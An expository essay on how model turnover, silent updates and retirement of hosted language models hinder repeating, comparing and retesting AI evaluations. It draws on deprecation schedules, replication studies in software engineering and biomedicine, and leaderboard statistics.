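# Model turnover, silent updates and retirement as obstacles to cumulative AI measurement

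## What cumulative measurement requires of its objects

Cumulative measurement is the building up of results that later researchers can check, compare with their own and add to. This is easier in most laboratory sciences because the things they study remain available and don't change. Copper conducts electricity as it did a century ago, so anyone who doubts an old figure can measure it again. But companies replace the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude within months, sometimes change a model without changing its name, and eventually shut old models down. It is an open question whether test results about such models can still add up to a science.

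### Models, names and versions

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far, and writes by repeatedly choosing a word based on those probabilities. Its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, determine how it behaves, together with the software that runs them. Some developers publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download, store and run them. These are called *open-weight models*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can undo such a release.

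A *closed model* is one whose weights the developer does not release. Outsiders can use it only as a *hosted model*, which runs on a provider's machines. They reach it over the internet, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe a hidden procedure that turns the user's text into the text that comes back. The procedure may involve several models, filters, a web search and instructions that the provider puts in front of the user's own, so a test of a closed model is a test of the whole service.

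A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date or version number in its name. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. For example, Anthropic's `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. But Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that, starting with the next generation, undated names such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` are also snapshots, so researchers cannot identify an alias just by its missing date. OpenAI offers an alias called `chat-latest`, and its *Changelog* (2026) records updates to the underlying model on 7 October and 24 November. Requesting a named snapshot instead of an alias is called *version pinning*.

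*Deprecation* is the announcement that a model will be withdrawn, and *retirement* is the withdrawal itself. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as deprecated on 30 September 2026, with retirement set for 30 November. After retirement, requests to an Anthropic model fail, so users can tell that it is gone. On some services, requests to the old name still work but go to a different model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that Groq, which hosts other developers' models, automatically moves requests for older versions of Meta's Llama to newer ones.

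### An early statement of the problem

Researchers noticed this problem soon after they began to study hosted models. In May 2023, *Clembench* (2023), a benchmark that has chat models play conversational games, warned that the models behind an interface might change at any time, so successive runs might differ arbitrarily. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. To identify the models it tested, *Clembench* could give only the time of each test and whatever version information was available.

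Four months later, La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023) turned the warning into a general argument in *Language-Models-as-a-Service*. The title refers to the arrangement in which a company runs a model centrally, sells access to it and returns only text. The paper groups the difficulties under accessibility, replicability, reliability and trustworthiness. The replicability problem arises from ordinary software practice. Providers continuously release new versions and replace or withdraw old ones, possibly with little notice. Researchers then cannot evaluate a withdrawn model or compare one version with another.

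La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in the journal version of the same paper, consider a hypothetical experiment that measured GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, in April and May 2023. On 11 May OpenAI removed GPT-3.5-legacy from its list of available models. After that, nobody could have rerun the experiment, and a reader checking the results would have had to rely on the historical data and the field's general confidence in the test method.

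La Malfa and colleagues also consider ways to deal with changing models, but most have flaws. Researchers might store short fingerprints (hashes) of a model's answers to fixed prompts and compare them later. But different models can give the same answer, and an unchanged model's answers can vary because hosted models usually generate text partly at random. According to several reports, the answers vary even at the setting that should remove the randomness. Providers might keep old models running, but that brings them no revenue and leaves known security holes open to attackers. At a minimum, La Malfa and colleagues want providers to hash each model's weights and log every change, so that researchers can match each benchmark result to the exact model that produced it.

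This argument rests on examples, without a count of how many studies have been harmed. Researchers can also rely on a provider's log only as far as they trust the provider. Three years later, Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models and found that none let outsiders verify that the model behind the API is the one in the published safety evaluation.

### Three operations and an invented example

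Measurements build on one another through three operations:

- **Repetition:** someone runs the old test on the old model again, to find out whether the published score was right.
- **Comparison:** a new model and an old one take the same test under the same conditions, which means the same prompts, tools and scoring.
- **Retesting:** someone devises a better test and runs it on the old model, to learn what the original researchers had no means of asking.

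Here is an invented case. In 2025 a research group reports that model A scored 62% on test 1. In 2026 another group reports that model B scores 71% on test 2. It is tempting to read this as nine points of progress. Write s(M, T) for the score of model M on test T. Then

s(B, 2) − s(A, 1) = [s(B, 2) − s(A, 2)] + [s(A, 2) − s(A, 1)]

The left side is the nine-point difference. On the right, s(B, 2) − s(A, 2) is the gap between the models on the same test, which is the comparison readers want, and s(A, 2) − s(A, 1) is the gap between the tests for the same model. The two published scores determine only the sum of these gaps. Separating them requires s(A, 2), the old model's score on the new test, which nobody has measured.

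**If A still runs unchanged**, researchers can give it test 2. If A scores 50%, B leads by 21 points and test 2 is much harder for A than test 1. If A scores 75%, B is four points worse than A and test 2 is the easier test for A. Both outcomes are consistent with the published scores, so we can't tell from those scores alone which model is better. Researchers can also give B test 1, and if the two tests rank the models differently, that is itself a finding. They can also repeat the original measurement. The score may not be exactly 62%, because repeated runs of an unchanged model vary somewhat (the size of this variation is the *noise floor*), but 61% or 63% would normally confirm the original result.

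**A has changed but kept its name.** A group asks the provider for A, runs test 2 and gets 66%. They publish that B leads A by five points. This is a fair comparison of two services that exist in 2026, but it may be badly wrong about the system that scored 62% in 2025, and the new result would not reveal the error. That earlier system might have scored 58% on test 2, which would make B's lead 13 points, or 70%, which would make it one point.

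Repeating a test only partly solves this problem. Suppose the group also reruns test 1 and "A" now scores 74%. Either the service has changed or the original 62% was a mistake, and the rerun cannot show which. A failed repetition counts against the original result when the object measured is stable, but here the original researchers can always reply that the model must have changed, and they may be right. A second score of 62% would be reassuring but not conclusive, because two different models can reach the same total by getting different questions right. *Breaking the Silence* (2023), a paper on the use of language models in software engineering research, describes a similar problem. When researchers present a new technique that runs on a closed model and beats earlier results, it is hard to tell whether the technique or an update to the model caused the improvement.

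**Once A is gone**, outsiders can never learn s(A, 2) or repeat the original measurement. Ten of the fifteen models in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) disappeared within ten weeks of the last measurement. B can still be compared with A on test 1 if the first group preserved the test, its prompts and its scoring rules. If B scores 80%, it is 18 points ahead of A's recorded 62%.

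That is much better than nothing, but it depends on a figure that nobody can check and on test 1 still being fair. La Malfa and colleagues describe two ways it may have become unfair. Test questions on the web end up in training data, and companies may also train on users' prompts, including those from people running benchmarks. B came later and had longer exposure to both, so some of the 18 points could come from memorization.

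A few claims still hold whatever happens to A. Michaelov and colleagues distinguish claims about how a model behaves from *existence proofs*, which need only one success, and consider a closed model good enough for an existence proof. If the record is sound, some system in 2025 could answer 62% of the questions in test 1, and that remains true even if A is later withdrawn.

### What each obstacle takes from a result

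People tend to run three complaints together: models change too fast, providers tinker with them, old ones vanish. These do different damage.

*Turnover*, the replacement of current models by newer ones, takes away a result's relevance. A's 62% is still true, but users and interest have moved to B. Turnover on its own doesn't destroy evidence. Hardly anyone would now call GPT-2 and BERT, language models from 2019 and earlier, current, but their weights are public under permissive licences, so anyone who doubts an old result can download either model and repeat the experiment.

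A *silent update* leaves researchers unsure which system they measured. Abraham and Bucknall define it as a behavioural or system change that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and a date. An undisclosed change to a safety filter or to the rules for routing requests between models counts, even if the weights stay the same. An announced change is a much smaller problem. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI announced that it had fixed a bug that degraded how both models read images. The names stayed the same, but anyone who had dated their image tests could sort them into before and after, and OpenAI advised customers to rerun their evaluations. After a silent update, nobody outside the provider knows when the change began, so once somebody discovers it, every earlier result under the model's name comes under some suspicion.

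Once a developer retires a model, outside researchers can't run it to check a published result, even if the result is correct and the model is clearly identified and still of interest. Anthropic lists this among the costs of its policy, noting that researchers "lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies." The loss may not be permanent, since Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, and it hopes to make past models available again at some point. Until it does, outside researchers still can't use the preserved models.

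The obstacles also make one another worse. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, so turnover is a cause of retirement. Retirement in turn makes silent updates harder to detect, since nobody can test a retired model to find out whether it had changed. But a remedy for one obstacle may not help with the others. For example, a provider could log every change to a model and still retire it.

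### The sceptical argument

Michaelov and colleagues point out that any inference about a model assumes that the model is stable, so that its past outputs are informative about whatever carries the same label today. Research on a model that has since retired, they write, "expires along with these models". They draw a limited moral from this, that scientists should prefer open-weight models for most purposes. A sceptic can push the same materials much further, to a conclusion about the measurement of AI as a whole:

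1. Measurements add up to a science only if later researchers can repeat old measurements, compare new models with old ones under the same conditions, and run new tests on old models.
2. Each of these operations requires access to the old model, and good grounds for believing that it is the same system the earlier researchers tested.
3. The most capable models, which matter most to users and governments, are mainly closed and hosted, so their providers alone decide whether they stay available and unchanged.
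4. Providers retire these models, often within two years of release, and until then can change them in ways that outsiders have no reliable means of verifying.
5. Results about an old model do not carry over to its successor, because nobody can assume that a new version behaves like the one before it.
6. Therefore results about the most capable models lapse as the models do, and the measurement of AI produces a series of dated reports on products instead of a body of knowledge that grows.

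## How long models stay available

The sceptic's fourth premise was that providers often retire models within two years of release. Anyone can check this against the dates that developers publish. The table below shows how many days passed between each model's release and its retirement on the developer's own API, and how many days' notice customers got. For Anthropic and OpenAI models, the retirement and notice dates come from the developers, and the release dates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The Gemini dates come from Google's *Gemini deprecations* and from Google Cloud, which sells access to the same models. An asterisk marks a date that was still in the future in early December 2026.

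| Model | Release | Retirement | Days available | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (second version) | 24 Sep 2024 | 24 Sep 2025 | 365 | not listed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 360 | 114 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 481 | not listed |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 389 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 365 | 61 |
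| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 427 | 61 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026* | 604 | 183 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026* | 491 | 183 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 snapshot) | 20 Nov 2024 | 14 Jan 2027* | 785 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027* | 640 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 22 Jan 2027* | 424 | 60 |

Ten of the eleven models were available for less than two years, and the median was 427 days, or about fourteen months. The premise therefore holds, and two years overstates how long Anthropic's recent models stay available.

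Lifespans also seem to be getting shorter. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its *Deprecations* gives 26 March 2026 as the end date for the first snapshot, three years later. Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, lasted about 22 months. Anthropic guarantees its current models for roughly a year. For example, it released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and will retire it no sooner than 28 May 2027.

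Preview versions can disappear much faster. Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025 and shut it down 111 days later, on 9 March 2026, replacing it with a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was a major model, which Epoch AI rates above GPT-5. Researchers who began studying it at launch had less than four months to think of every test they would want to run on it.

### Notice periods

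Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It once gave much longer notice (189 days for Claude 3 Opus), but every notice since December 2025 has run for 60 to 62 days. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as the versions tuned for chat or for its coding tool Codex. Previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons.

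The last GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 don't fit these rules. OpenAI lists 14 October 2026 as the notice date and 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date, 92 days later. Neither model looks like a preview or a specialised variant, and OpenAI's listing includes no safety or compliance reason. In the title of a 30 October thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained of a shutdown "without required notice". OpenAI also announces retirements by email, so some customers may have heard earlier. Anyone who hadn't, and who had planned a study of GPT-4.1 around the six-month rule, lost half the time they were counting on.

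Sixty days is enough to rerun an old test if the code still works and somebody has the budget. It helps much less with retesting the model on a better test, which may not exist until years after the model is no longer available.

### Different dates on different hosts

A model can remain available after its developer retires it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers on its Bedrock service and sets its own retirement dates for them. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026, but Bedrock kept it in most regions until 10 September, a gap of 143 days that Abraham and Bucknall also recorded. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives later dates for six other regions: 13 November in Seoul, Mumbai, Singapore, Zurich and São Paulo, and 27 November in Canada.

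In a more extreme case, Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, but AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 13 November 2026 as the model's end date in three Asian regions. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 are no longer available through Anthropic's own API, but AWS plans to keep them on Bedrock until 8 January and 8 April 2027, respectively.

In December 2026 a researcher could still repeat an experiment on Opus 4.1 with the right kind of account. Once Bedrock moves a model into its "legacy" stage, new customers can't use it, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity. The developer may also raise the price for the final months. These rules make sense for a company that needs time to move a product off the old model, but they shut out the person most likely to attempt an independent replication, who works in a different group and may never have used the model.

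Google Cloud similarly blocks new access one month before a model retires. At least one developer met a restriction that Google's lifecycle page did not mention. *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that a new project could not reach Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the listed shutdown date was 16 October 2026. Google had earlier postponed that date from 17 June, which Google Cloud still listed in March. A published retirement date is therefore only a rough guide to when a particular researcher will lose access.

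A model can also stay available longer in an API than in an app. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 118 days after its release, but will keep it in the API until 1 April 2027. Studies done by typing questions to GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT could therefore no longer be repeated in that app more than a year before the model's official retirement.

### Losing the lead

A model usually stops being the best one available long before its developer withdraws it. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026, the organization calculated how long each top-scoring model had held the lead. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest in that period, at 98 days.

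This count makes the turnover look a little faster than it was. Epoch AI treats any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and it says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also ranks the models by today's estimates, which may differ from what people believed at the time. But a stricter count would not change the broad picture.

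GPT-5 led for 61 days and will have been available on the API for 491, about seven-eighths of them as a former leader. This weakens the sceptical argument. If a new leader arrives every seven weeks and each stays available for about sixty weeks, roughly eight successive leaders should be available at any time. For most of a year after model B appears, a research group can probably give the same new test to B and to the model it replaced, and so obtain the score that was missing in the invented example.

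But somebody has to do it during that year. Interest moves to the new leading model within weeks, and a group with a limited budget has little reason to spend it on the previous one. By the time a historical comparison looks valuable, the old model may no longer be available.

### Retirement and publication

Academic publishing is slow by comparison. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch in biomedicine. They searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for original articles from January 2022 to March 2026 that applied a named language model to a biomedical task. They used GPT-4o to extract model names from 61,077 abstracts, and two human reviewers checked 50 of the results and found 96.2% accuracy. They then looked up release and retirement dates for the 50 most common models. Restricting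 the data to these models left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, with a paper that names three models counted three times.

In 41.6% of these mentions, the developer had retired the model by publication or was due to retire it within the next two years. Only 2.9% named a model that had already been retired on the day of publication, so in most of these cases readers could rerun the work at first but not later. The abstract gives a median of 538 days between publication and retirement, and the body gives a mean of 546. Both may be right, and both mean that readers typically had about eighteen months. These figures cover only models with a known retirement date.

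GPT-4 raises the average considerably because it accounts for more than a quarter of all mentions, and papers that used it had an average of 660 days of availability left. Papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average of 98 days left, and a third of them came out after Anthropic had retired the model. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average was 58 days, and 43 of 101 papers came out after its retirement. GPT-5 papers have an average of 345 days left. If models keep lasting about fourteen months, the time left for future papers will probably be closer to the figures for these newer models than to GPT-4's.

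The 41.6% is also out of date because of GPT-4o, the second most common model with about 1,300 mentions. The table in Wolfrath and colleagues' paper marks it as active with no retirement date, so none of those mentions could count towards the total. (The text of the paper does list GPT-4o among the models with announced dates. The confusion may come from the snapshots, because OpenAI had already set a date for the one from May 2024 but not for the two later ones.) The notice of 14 October 2026 set GPT-4o's retirement for 14 January 2027, so every paper that used it and appeared on or after 14 January 2025 now falls inside the two-year window.

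If all the GPT-4o mentions moved into the at-risk group, the total would rise from 41.6% to about 56%. That is an upper limit, because OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and some of the papers came out that year. If a fifth of the papers did, the total would be about 53%. The same notice covers the August 2024 snapshot that Wolfrath and colleagues used to extract the model names. They used it through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which may keep it longer, but nobody will be able to rerun that step on OpenAI's own API after January.

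The result also depends on which mentions the study counts. Open-weight models make up 12.2% of the mentions, and the study treats them as never retiring. Another 10.1% are products such as Microsoft Copilot, which have no public schedule for the models behind them. Among the 6,936 mentions of commercial API models, the at-risk share was already 53.6% before the GPT-4o notice. The study left out mentions of plain "ChatGPT" or "Claude" because nobody could match them to a particular model. Those papers may be harder to repeat than any it counted.

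The study measures how long published work can be rerun, which in this field is often less time than a follow-up study would take to plan, run and publish. It does not show that the findings in these papers are wrong, or that anyone was about to check them, and the two-year cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

### Why developers retire models

Anthropic cites capacity as its reason for retiring models. A hosted model has to stay loaded on expensive chips to answer promptly, and while it does, those chips can't serve its successor. In its notices of September 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI instead said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. In the earlier notice, it added that use of the models was declining. OpenAI didn't mention cost in either notice, but cost very likely plays a part when a company stops serving models that few people use.

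OpenAI (2026) also gave low usage as its main reason for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and OpenAI wanted to concentrate on the models that most people use. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o once, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back after some paying subscribers objected. So developers do respond when enough customers want to keep an old model. Researchers are unlikely to have that influence because they account for so little usage. A replication might send a few thousand requests in one week, long after almost everyone else has stopped using the model.

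La Malfa and colleagues' claim that old models bring providers no revenue is no longer quite true. Bedrock's higher prices in a model's last months suggest that some customers will pay extra to delay switching models, and AWS allows for private arrangements with the developer after the end date. OpenAI can in some cases provide dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, so it can evidently still run some models that it no longer offers to everyone at the ordinary price. A research group that wants an exception has to ask OpenAI's sales team.

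## What can no longer be tested after a model is retired

OpenAI withdrew Codex, a family of models trained to write program code, in March 2023 with three days' notice. It had offered Codex since 2021 as a free, limited beta. A customer posted the notice in *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The notice lists four models, including code-davinci-002, and gives 23 March as the end date. OpenAI explained that its newer GPT-3.5 models had become good at coding and encouraged everyone to switch to them. But Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, noted that people also used Codex for many purposes other than code.

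Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticized OpenAI's policies in AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. They found 96 computer science preprints since August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract. They thought more papers were affected, since some had appeared elsewhere and others were still in draft. The count could also be too high, because an abstract can mention Codex when the paper never ran it. Kapoor and Narayanan also worried about newer models, because OpenAI's policy at the time was to keep each snapshot for only three months. GPT-4's first snapshot, however, lasted three years.

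OpenAI partly reversed its decision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company hadn't realised how much people liked the model and would keep supporting it for researchers. Researchers had to apply through a form. Kapoor and Narayanan complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew who counted as a researcher, how long approval would take or when the programme would end.

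Codex also remained available on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where customers who had set up code-davinci-002 before 6 July 2023 could use it until 5 July 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. Some people could therefore still have repeated the papers' experiments for about fifteen months after 23 March 2023, but from July 2023 newcomers could no longer start on Azure and needed OpenAI's approval to use the model.

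### An attempt to repeat old studies

When Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published experiments for *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, they found that some of the models, including Codex, were no longer available. They searched the 425 articles from a leading 2024 software engineering conference and found 78 that ran experiments with language models. They added seven from a second conference, choosing only articles whose code and data had earned a badge from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

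Of these 85 articles, 69 used OpenAI models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed at first to come with complete, working code and data, and only five of those proved complete enough to run. Angermeir and colleagues ran each up to 30 times, or until the cost reached about $500. They counted a published figure as reproduced if it fell within a 95% interval estimated from their own runs. By this standard they partly reproduced two studies and failed to reproduce the other three.

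Retired models explain only a small part of this. Thirty-five of the 85 articles came with no code or data, and another 15 came with material too incomplete to recover. Even among the 18 more promising studies, retirement was one problem of several. Missing pieces of code affected six studies, unspecified versions of software libraries affected six, and retired models affected five. (The text of the paper gives "at least four", but its table lists five.)

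Angermeir and colleagues managed to run two of those five studies using models that were still available. For each of the other three, they recorded at least one more fault, such as broken code or an outside interface that no longer existed. So a retired model was not the only recorded obstacle in any of the 18 studies.

Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers and also found persistent gaps in code, documentation and version records. AI companies do not cause most of these faults, and researchers can often repair them. Angermeir and colleagues installed older libraries and rebuilt a missing scoring program from its description, but they could do nothing about a retired model. If researchers became better at publishing their code, retirement would therefore account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

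In one of the five studies, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a model summarises program code better when the prompt includes three kinds of automatically extracted information about the code. They ran most of their experiments on code-davinci-002, including the ones that measured how much each kind of information helped. Nobody can repeat those experiments now that the model has been retired.

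Angermeir and colleagues could test only the combined method, and the version of GPT-3.5 they used may have been newer than the original. The method still did slightly better than the ordinary prompt for Java, but it did worse for Python and PHP. This result is useful to software developers who use the method today, but it doesn't show whether the published improvement was real on the model that Ahmed and colleagues used.

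In another case, the problem was poor records. Pan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 successfully translated 79.9% of Python programs into other programming languages, but they did not name the snapshot they used. Angermeir and colleagues therefore had to pick one, and their fifteen new runs gave an interval of 45.6% to 55.3%. The gap of nearly 30 points may come from the choice of snapshot, a difference in the surrounding software or a mistake in the original study. Keeping every GPT-4 snapshot available would have helped only by letting researchers try them one by one.

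The partial successes also call for caution. For one way of prompting GPT-3.5 to find security flaws, precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) ranged from 50% to 82% across 30 runs. The published figure of 75.2% counts as reproduced, but almost any plausible figure would when results vary that much between runs.

### Ten models withdrawn within ten weeks

Dipankar Sarkar encountered model retirement sooner, while still working on *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*. Sarkar asked models to list the parts of a prompt, such as rules and conditions, and measured how far the lists overlapped when a model received the same request more than once. Sarkar made the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026, using a single commercial service that hosts open models.

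On 16 June, five days after the last measurement, the service withdrew three of the fifteen models named in the study, and on 15 July it withdrew seven more. When Sarkar requested all fifteen again on 17 August, the service returned an error with a retirement date for each of the ten, which rules out a temporary fault. Four of them had appeared in the published ranking of eight models. Sarkar had either tried each of the other six without getting enough results to rank it or considered it as a substitute.

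These losses are less final than the loss of Codex. The models were open, so someone with suitable hardware can probably still download and run Google's Gemma 3 12B, which came second in the ranking. But the software around the weights would differ, and Sarkar could not verify which weights the service had been running, so any difference from the original figures would be hard to interpret.

The withdrawals left several of Sarkar's questions open, including which of the top two models was better. When Sarkar repeatedly resampled the prompts and recalculated the ranking, each of the two kept its place only 68% of the time. The leader's score also depended on just three prompts. More measurements could have separated the models, but the service withdrew both on 15 July.

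Sarkar also tried to check whether the ranking held on a harder test, which used real prompts whose parts nobody had marked. By then only four of the eight ranked models were still available. Their order was similar on both tests (rank correlation 0.80), but with so few models the similarity could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20).

A third question was whether the study's own software had caused requests to a DeepSeek model to fail. All 27 logged requests had failed, which was part of the reason an earlier version of the study concluded that models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar later suspected the software's 60-second limit on answers. Newer models often write out long reasoning first, and one that Sarkar tested took 77.7 seconds. But the service had retired the DeepSeek model, so Sarkar could not retest it with a longer limit and withdrew the conclusion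 without establishing the cause.

### Rankings built from votes

Retirement can also affect the scores of models that are still running, if those scores depend on comparisons with other models. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by the organisation LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. No model meets every other model, so the operators calculate the ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model i a positive number π_i, its strength, and assumes that

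P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The odds that i beats j are then π_i / π_j. Odds can be multiplied along a chain of opponents:

π_A / π_C = (π_A / π_B) × (π_B / π_C)

An old model can keep its place in a ranking based on head-to-head votes after it is retired. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which is odds of 1.5, and B beats C in two-thirds of votes, which is odds of 2. The odds that A beats C are then 1.5 × 2 = 3, or a 75% chance, even if A and C were never compared directly. This works even if A was retired before C was released, as long as B was available long enough to be compared with both.

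The method can compare models that never faced each other only if a shared opponent, or a longer chain of opponents, links them. If every model from 2024 left the Arena before any model from 2025 arrived, there would be no such link. Multiplying the strengths of all the 2025 models by ten would not change the ratios within each year, so it would not change the predicted result of any pairing that people had voted on. The votes would fit equally well whether the 2025 models were better than the old ones, worse or about the same.

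Even one link between the groups may not be enough. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a condition that the mathematician Lester Ford published in 1957. For every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group must have beaten the other at least once. If one group wins every vote between them, the best-fitting gap between the groups is infinite.

Singh and colleagues examined 243 public models on the Arena between January 2024 and April 2025. The operators listed 47 as retired, but the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models to voters, and Singh and colleagues count these as silently removed. The two groups add up to 252, so at least nine of the 205 were publicly listed as retired. Removal from the Arena is also different from retirement by the developer, since many of these models may still run elsewhere. The effect on the ranking is the same,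 however, because the model collects no new votes.

Singh and colleagues ran two simulations to show how removing a model can distort a ranking. In the first, four invented models competed on two kinds of task. Model B, for instance, beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% of the time on the second. Over 2,000 votes, the tasks shifted from mostly the first kind to mostly the second. D was removed halfway through, so its early losses still counted, but it could not win later votes on the tasks that suited it. The final ranking placed A and D too low and B and C too high.

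The second simulation ranked seven invented models. The calculated ranking matched their true strengths when all of them could be compared with one another, but it put four of the seven in the wrong place when the votes split them into unconnected groups.

Singh and colleagues chose the models and win rates for their simulations, so the results show what can happen but don't measure any error in the Arena's published ranking. The researchers had no access to the Arena's complete voting records. A full split between generations seems unlikely, since several successive leading models are usually available at the same time.

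The changing mix of prompts is probably the more serious problem. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model retired in 2023 therefore has a score based largely on English conversations, while newer models' scores are based on a more multilingual mix. Adding more shared opponents does not correct for this difference.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, an AI company that had submitted its own models to the Arena. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's claims, including how much developers gain by testing many private versions before a release. It does not dispute the count of removed models or the argument about shared opponents, and in it the operators promise to mark retired models explicitly.

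LMArena explains in its published policy that it reweights votes so that scores stay unbiased no matter how often the Arena shows each model. Reweighting can correct for a pair of models with few votes but not for a pair with none, and it can't recover how a model that left the Arena in 2023 would answer prompts from 2025.

Even a well-connected ranking can be wrong about a particular pair. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) compares direct and indirect evidence on two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. The larger model won 64.7% of the 7,797 non-tied votes between them, but their results against other models implied it would win only 60.3%. The standard error of the direct figure is about half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

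The comparison concerns two closely related models, and the error may be smaller for unrelated ones. But the same situation arises when a new model is released after its predecessor has been retired, because the two often belong to the same family and can be compared only through indirect evidence.

### Saved answers

Sarkar could do one new analysis of the withdrawn models because the study had saved 293 complete answers. The prompts contained rules that their author had marked, so Sarkar could compare each saved answer with the marks without querying a model again. On average, the models had found 86% of the marked parts, but nearly one in five of the parts they presented as copied did not correspond to any mark in the prompt. Mistral Large 3 was slightly more consistent but less accurate than the much smaller Ministral 3 8B, which the service had since withdrawn.

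In the invented example, model A scored 62% on test 1. Suppose test 1 has 100 questions and the answer key turns out to be wrong for ten of them. If the original group saved A's answers, anyone can correct the key, rescore A, and give model B the same 100 questions for a fair comparison. If the group published only the total, nobody knows how many of A's 62 points came from the faulty questions.

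Saved answers therefore allow comparison on the old test, as long as the new model is tested under the same conditions. They allow only partial repetition, because a second group can check the scoring but cannot find out whether A would have given the same answers on another day. Retesting remains impossible because A was never given the questions in test 2. Researchers can still examine the old answers for something new, such as how often A expressed uncertainty, but they are limited to the questions asked at the time.

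Archives are easier to combine when they share a format. Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026 by researchers from several institutions, is one attempt to create one. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to make a score appear on a model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, with a link back to the full record. But storing individual answers is optional in Every Eval Ever, and a record without them cannot be rescored question by question. OpenEval, another shared repository, organizes its data by question and keeps the models' responses with each one.

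Publishing the questions with the answers makes later models more likely to train on them. An archive also needs storage that lasts. OpenAI listed 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its dashboard for running and viewing evaluations, which put results kept only there at risk. Angermeir and colleagues found that one article with an ACM badge for available materials no longer had any because the repository had expired.

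### Preserved weights and private access

Developers can go further and keep the model itself. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights. This does not by itself restore any of the three operations for outsiders, but it keeps them possible, because a model cannot be brought back once its weights are deleted. Anthropic's staff could also run a new test on an old model and publish the result, though other researchers would have to take that result on trust.

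Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 (earlier called Claude 3 Opus) on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to all paying users of its app, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Researchers and developers can also request API access, which Anthropic says it intends to grant liberally.

If Anthropic serves the same version of Opus 3 as before, researchers with API access can once again repeat an old experiment on it, compare it with a newer model or give it a test that did not exist in 2024. The app is less suitable for repeating an API experiment, because Anthropic may add its own instructions there.

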